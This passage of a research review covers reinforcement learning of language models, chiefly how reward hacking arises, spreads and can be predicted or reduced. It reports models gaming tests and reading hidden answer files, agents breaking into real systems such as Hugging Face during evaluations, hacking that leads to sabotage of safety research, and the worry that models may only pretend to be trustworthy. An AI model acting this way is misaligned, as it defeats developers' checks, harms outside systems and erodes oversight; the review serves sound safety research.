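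Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they found that reinforcement learning preserved other abilities better than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning lowered the model's average score across six tests outside math by 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct reinforcement learning barely lowered it. The combined method also preserved these abilities and had the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower.

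### Relaxing the penalty where the model is unsure

If a KL penalty does limit discovery, developers could weaken it only where the model needs to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) tested this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* on a small GPT-2 model that adds numbers by writing out each step. They trained it on numbers with up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Most of its mistakes came at a few "critical tokens", where it had to handle the extra digit and tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. A mistake there always made the answer wrong, and the model was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

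Their modified penalty multiplies the usual term for each token by a power of the original model's certainty:

$$J(s)^{b}\, \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}, \qquad J(s) = \frac{H_{\max} - H(s)}{H_{\max}}.$$

Here $H(s)$ is the entropy of the original model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches $H_{\max}$ when all tokens are equally likely. The exponent $b$ sets how strongly uncertainty relaxes the penalty. In the seven-digit model, certainty was 0.13 lower on average at critical tokens. If certainty is 0.99 at ordinary tokens and 0.86 at critical ones, then with $b = 10$ the penalty keeps 90% of its strength at ordinary tokens but only 22% at critical ones.

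The model learned eight-digit addition much better with the modified penalty. With the ordinary penalty, its probability of choosing the right critical token kept falling back toward the starting value. The result held over a wide range of exponents, but only for one small model and one arithmetic task. The method can't help when the original model is confidently wrong, because the penalty stays strong. The original model's uncertainty also doesn't show that departing from its behavior is safe. If it gives similar probabilities to a safe and a harmful action, the modified penalty would relax for both.

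Another result from the same study suggests that a better start can reduce exploration. Models trained on longer numbers began reinforcement learning with higher accuracy but tended to level off. Vassoyan and colleagues think these models made too few early mistakes to prompt much exploration, and that their remaining errors, such as miscopied digits, followed less of a pattern.

### New mathematics from models trained on human text

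By late 2026, models that had started from human text were finding mathematical results that no person had found. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. About 45% of the papers include computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

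In December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether every linear operator (the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a matrix) on a certain kind of space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an internal model built a counterexample, and a formal version of the proof passed computer checks.

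These results rule out the strongest form of the worry, that a model trained on human writing can only repeat what people already know. They are compatible with the findings on sharpening, because a new proof can consist of familiar steps in an order nobody had tried, and a model that makes each step more reliably can complete much longer proofs.

The proofs don't show which stage of training or search was responsible. The models may have learned the important ideas from papers during pretraining, picked up new methods during reinforcement learning, or found the proofs through long reasoning and many attempts on each problem, since a single prompt can start a great deal of computation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems and the same amount of search, then compare what it finds. Even that wouldn't show which discoveries training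 on human text rules out, because no model trained without human text has attempted the same problems.

As in Go, failed attempts at a proof harm nobody, so a model can search far from familiar ideas without endangering anyone.

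## Does starting from human behavior limit harm in language-model training?

Optimists argue that starting from human text makes language models less likely to learn to cheat. People asked to fix a program usually look for the bug. A model that imitates them should mostly do the same, so it should rarely try stranger approaches that training could reward.

However, human text also describes cheating and breaking into computers, so training on it can make hacks easier for a model to find. A model that typed random characters could hardly fool a programming test, because its programs wouldn't run. After training on human text, a model can write working programs and recognize when a trick described in that text would work, so it doesn't need a blind search to find a hack.

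In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test calculated their scores. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during tests, discounting evidence that the systems were real. Incidents like these don't show how much of the behavior came from pretraining and how much from later training, but controlled experiments on smaller models can provide more evidence.

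### How rare a hack has to be

One way to test the hopeful argument is to plant a harmless reward hack and vary how often the model finds it by chance. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes such experiments on a 1-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward included a secret bonus for using a particular word.

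| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (48% of stories at step 100) |

Rare words took longer to spread, but they all did. This doesn't establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that no hack is rare enough to be safe. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/640, so "Tuesday", the rarest word, apparently appeared in one story out of 640. That is more than 1,500 times as common as a one-in-a-million behavior, which a training run may never sample. Counts of one, two and three stories are also too small to rank the three rarest words reliably.

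Besides frequency, the difficulty of the official task affected how quickly the secret word took over. In another set of experiments, the word was always "silver", and the official task was to write a short text that met a list of requirements. When the model earned credit only for meeting every requirement, which it almost never did, "silver" took over after 38 steps. When it had to meet only one easy requirement, which it always did, this took 47 steps. When partial credit let it improve gradually, it took 58 or 77 steps, depending on the number of requirements. If all the answers score the same on the official task, the secret bonus is the only difference training can reinforce.

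In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied more realistic hacks in 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. One loophole let the model earn full reward by passing checks it had written itself, and the other by matching the examples in the problem statement. The evidence is much stronger for the first loophole, which accounts for 305 of the runs. The researchers recorded the step at which hacks first made up half of the model's answers.

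Hacks sometimes took longer to take over in a model that hacked more often at the start. With the same starting model, the timing changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Hacks took over sooner when more answers were drawn, as one would expect if the model has to find a hack by chance first. They also took over sooner when training started with easy problems. The default recipe included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which didn't stop hacks from taking over.

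GRPO's weights help explain why difficulty matters. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and one of them is a hack that earns full reward. If the other 15 fail, the hack gets a weight of 3.87. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, the hack's weight falls to 0.88, the same as each honest solution's. Hacks should therefore spread fastest on problems the model can't solve. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems has its effect for a similar reason, because it concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

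An exploit that is rare early in training can later become the most common one. With the second loophole, many early answers were wrong programs that happened to pass the examples. Programs that memorized the examples were much rarer at first but eventually replaced them, probably because memorizing works on almost any problem, while a wrong program that passes by luck does so on only one.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Prime Intellect's story experiment varied only the rewarded word, and the word's initial frequency predicted the timing fairly well. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and recipes, so other influences could outweigh frequency. A developer who measures how often a model hacks before training learns something about the risk, but not when hacking will take over.

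To predict when hacking takes over, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probability of an honest solution, a hack and anything else for each problem. It uses a few real runs to learn how each sampled answer changes these probabilities for the same problem and for others. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median timing for the larger one with an average error of 11.3% across eight recipes, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of a recipe were used to predict five others. Both errors are zero for one recipe with a lower learning rate, presumably because hacking never took over before training ended. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

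The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orders for the problems. In real training, these orders nearly doubled the average number of steps before hacking took over. The delay helps a developer who plans to stop training early, but it only postpones the hacking.

### What a model learns before it hacks

A model can be close to hacking even when its rate of hacking is low. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions, some of them hacks, and asked it whether each one really solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the replies.

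| What the researchers observed | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| The model judges whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| It recognizes what the tests accept | 47 |
| It explains how to exploit them | 103 |
| It does all three for 35% of the hacks | 124 |
| At least 25% of its own answers are hacks, in two checks in a row | 164 |

The combined score, which measures how often the model did all three, crossed its threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The exact lead depends on the thresholds, but the score also predicted hacking that the current hacking rate didn't. Versions of the model with a high combined score that hacked in fewer than 5% of their answers were hacking in 37% twenty steps later. Versions with a low score that already hacked in 15% to 30% of their answers were at only 25% after the same interval.

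The model also kept this knowledge after it had mostly stopped hacking. When the researchers rewarded only real solutions, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the combined score barely changed. After they restored the loopholes, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model that has stopped hacking may therefore be much closer to doing it again than one that never learned to hack. The honest baseline for the combined score was about 0.15, which suggests that the model had some of this knowledge before reinforcement learning began.

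Models can also discover hacks while they work, without further training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had three models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, and gave them access to a set of files, including a hidden one that contained the answer. Each model played 20 series of ten games and remembered the earlier games in a series. The models often took several games to find and use the file, and after that they almost always used it again.

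A simpler explanation for the hacking that the researchers call "addictive" is that the model remembers where the answer is. Two other models never hacked in this setup. Across three puzzles, most models hacked more as the puzzles got harder. Forbidding hacks reduced the rate but not to zero.

Although pretraining influences where an agent looks, hacks that are rare in short training samples may be common by the end of a long task. An agent that works for hours can look around, fail, and try something else many times within a single attempt.

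### Same pretraining, different rates of hacking

If pretraining determined how much a model hacks, two models with the same pretraining should hack about equally often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two such models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. V3 was post-trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Both worked on multi-step tasks, such as analyzing logs or speeding up a program, that had honest solutions but also allowed shortcuts.

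V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Models with the same pretraining can therefore differ greatly in how often they exploit shortcuts.

The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. The two models were trained differently after pretraining, and Thaman describes the comparison as observational. V3's fine-tuning may have taught it to avoid shortcuts, which would produce a gap even if reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero nothing new about cheating. Testing the base model on the same tasks would help separate these explanations, though a base model may be too poor at using tools for a fair test.

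Thaman also reports a similar gap for each of four task types, but these figures deserve less weight. Each type had 60 scored steps plus some of the 35 longer task chains, so a single exploit would put its rate above 1%. V3's reported rates are between 0.4% and 0.8%, which means they can't be simple proportions of these runs.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to frequent hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained with it, never exploited shortcuts on the standard tasks, and exploited them in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on harder versions. Those two increases could be due to chance, but all 13 models in the study hacked more on the harder versions. When Thaman made the test environments more secure by restricting access to files and protecting the scoring, the average hacking rate across models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant drop in task success.

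The starting model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, in which Qwen 3 models trained with reinforcement learning hacked less than the researchers expected. In fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. But Qwen 3 models can still learn to hack, as they did in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

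### When hacking leads to other misconduct

The hopeful argument depends on training mainly strengthening the behavior it rewards. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found an important exception. They gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments where the hacks worked. According to Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*, the model learned to hack and also became worse in ways unrelated to programming. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

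Because the model knew about the hacks in advance, the experiment shows what can happen once a model knows them, but not how often a model would discover them by itself. The earlier sampling argument applies to the hack, which has to appear in an answer before training can reward it, but not to the sabotage, which became more likely without earning any reward.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a partial remedy. If the model was told during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to hack but didn't develop the wider misconduct. The effect seems to depend on what hacking implies about the one who does it. In human writing, characters who cheat often do other bad things, and a model that learns to cheat may take on more of such a character. The instructions may prevent this by making the hack permissible.

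Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a 70-billion-parameter model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and told the model about two hacks. Models that learned to hack averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across ten measures of misconduct. Models that had permission to hack scored about the same as models that never learned to. Permission to hack may not always help, since Jose and Stastny mention another replication, on different models, in which it had no measurable benefit.

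The researchers then tried to provide the same protection before reinforcement learning by changing the model's beliefs. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents (roughly 200 million tokens) describing reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws. In conversation, the model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But it also learned to hack sooner, after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, and its misconduct scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55. Some of this increase appeared before reinforcement learning began.

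The documents taught the model about the hacks and made it more favorable toward them, so faster hacking isn't surprising. The wider misconduct is harder to explain. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but don't easily replace one the model already learned in ordinary pretraining. In a control experiment, documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views did lead models that learned to hack to express those views. The size of these effects is uncertain because each condition had only four or five runs, but the scores of hacking models trained with the documents didn't overlap with the scores of those trained without them.

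### Giving the model a better start

Developers can change pretraining itself instead of relying on whatever habits human text contains. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters. Software rated each sentence of the training text, for example for offensive language, and marked it as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker.

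Marking the text with ratings throughout pretraining cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same ratings. On a measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, it scored 0.0013, while fine-tuning scored 0.0018 when it took up half of the training and 0.0023 when it took up a tenth. The models still produced bad text when an automated search looked for prompts that would provoke it.

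Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied the idea to AI behavior. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For some models, they also included artificial documents, about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves either well or badly. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options, one of them harmful. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option.

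| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing text about AI. The improvement on the other scenarios matters most because the researchers had written thousands of documents about each scenario in the first group. The effect also persisted after both models received identical fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Average scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

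Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that knowing more about bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in later training. This fits the 2023 result, where the model learned from bad text as long as it was labeled.

These results are encouraging, but Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training that causes the most concern. Their test of choosing between two written options shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model does over a long task with real tools. They also found that good examples don't prevent narrow harmful training from causing broad misconduct, the problem seen in the hacking experiments.

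In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested persistence more severely, on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which an AI chooses ships for trade routes. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest of the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

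The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was to choose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens about it. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. With supervised fine-tuning, a 26-billion-parameter model exposed to text about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than one that wasn't. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

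The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues point out that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones they tested. Unlike honesty, an invented charter has no support in ordinary human text. Still, a training environment with loopholes provides the same kind of conflicting evidence, because each successful hack rewards the model for acting against its earlier examples. If 2% is enough to override those examples, developers would have to find nearly all the loopholes.

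Larger experiments may not settle an objection raised in an online discussion of Tice and colleagues' results. One participant argued that a document about a well-behaved AI fits both a trustworthy AI and one that only pretends to be trustworthy until it can no longer be stopped. Another replied that documents could describe AIs that, for many years, pass up real opportunities to seize power, which would count against pretending. Models with 7 billion parameters aren't capable enough to carry out such a deception, so experiments of that size can't show whether a stronger model would learn to be trustworthy or to pretend.
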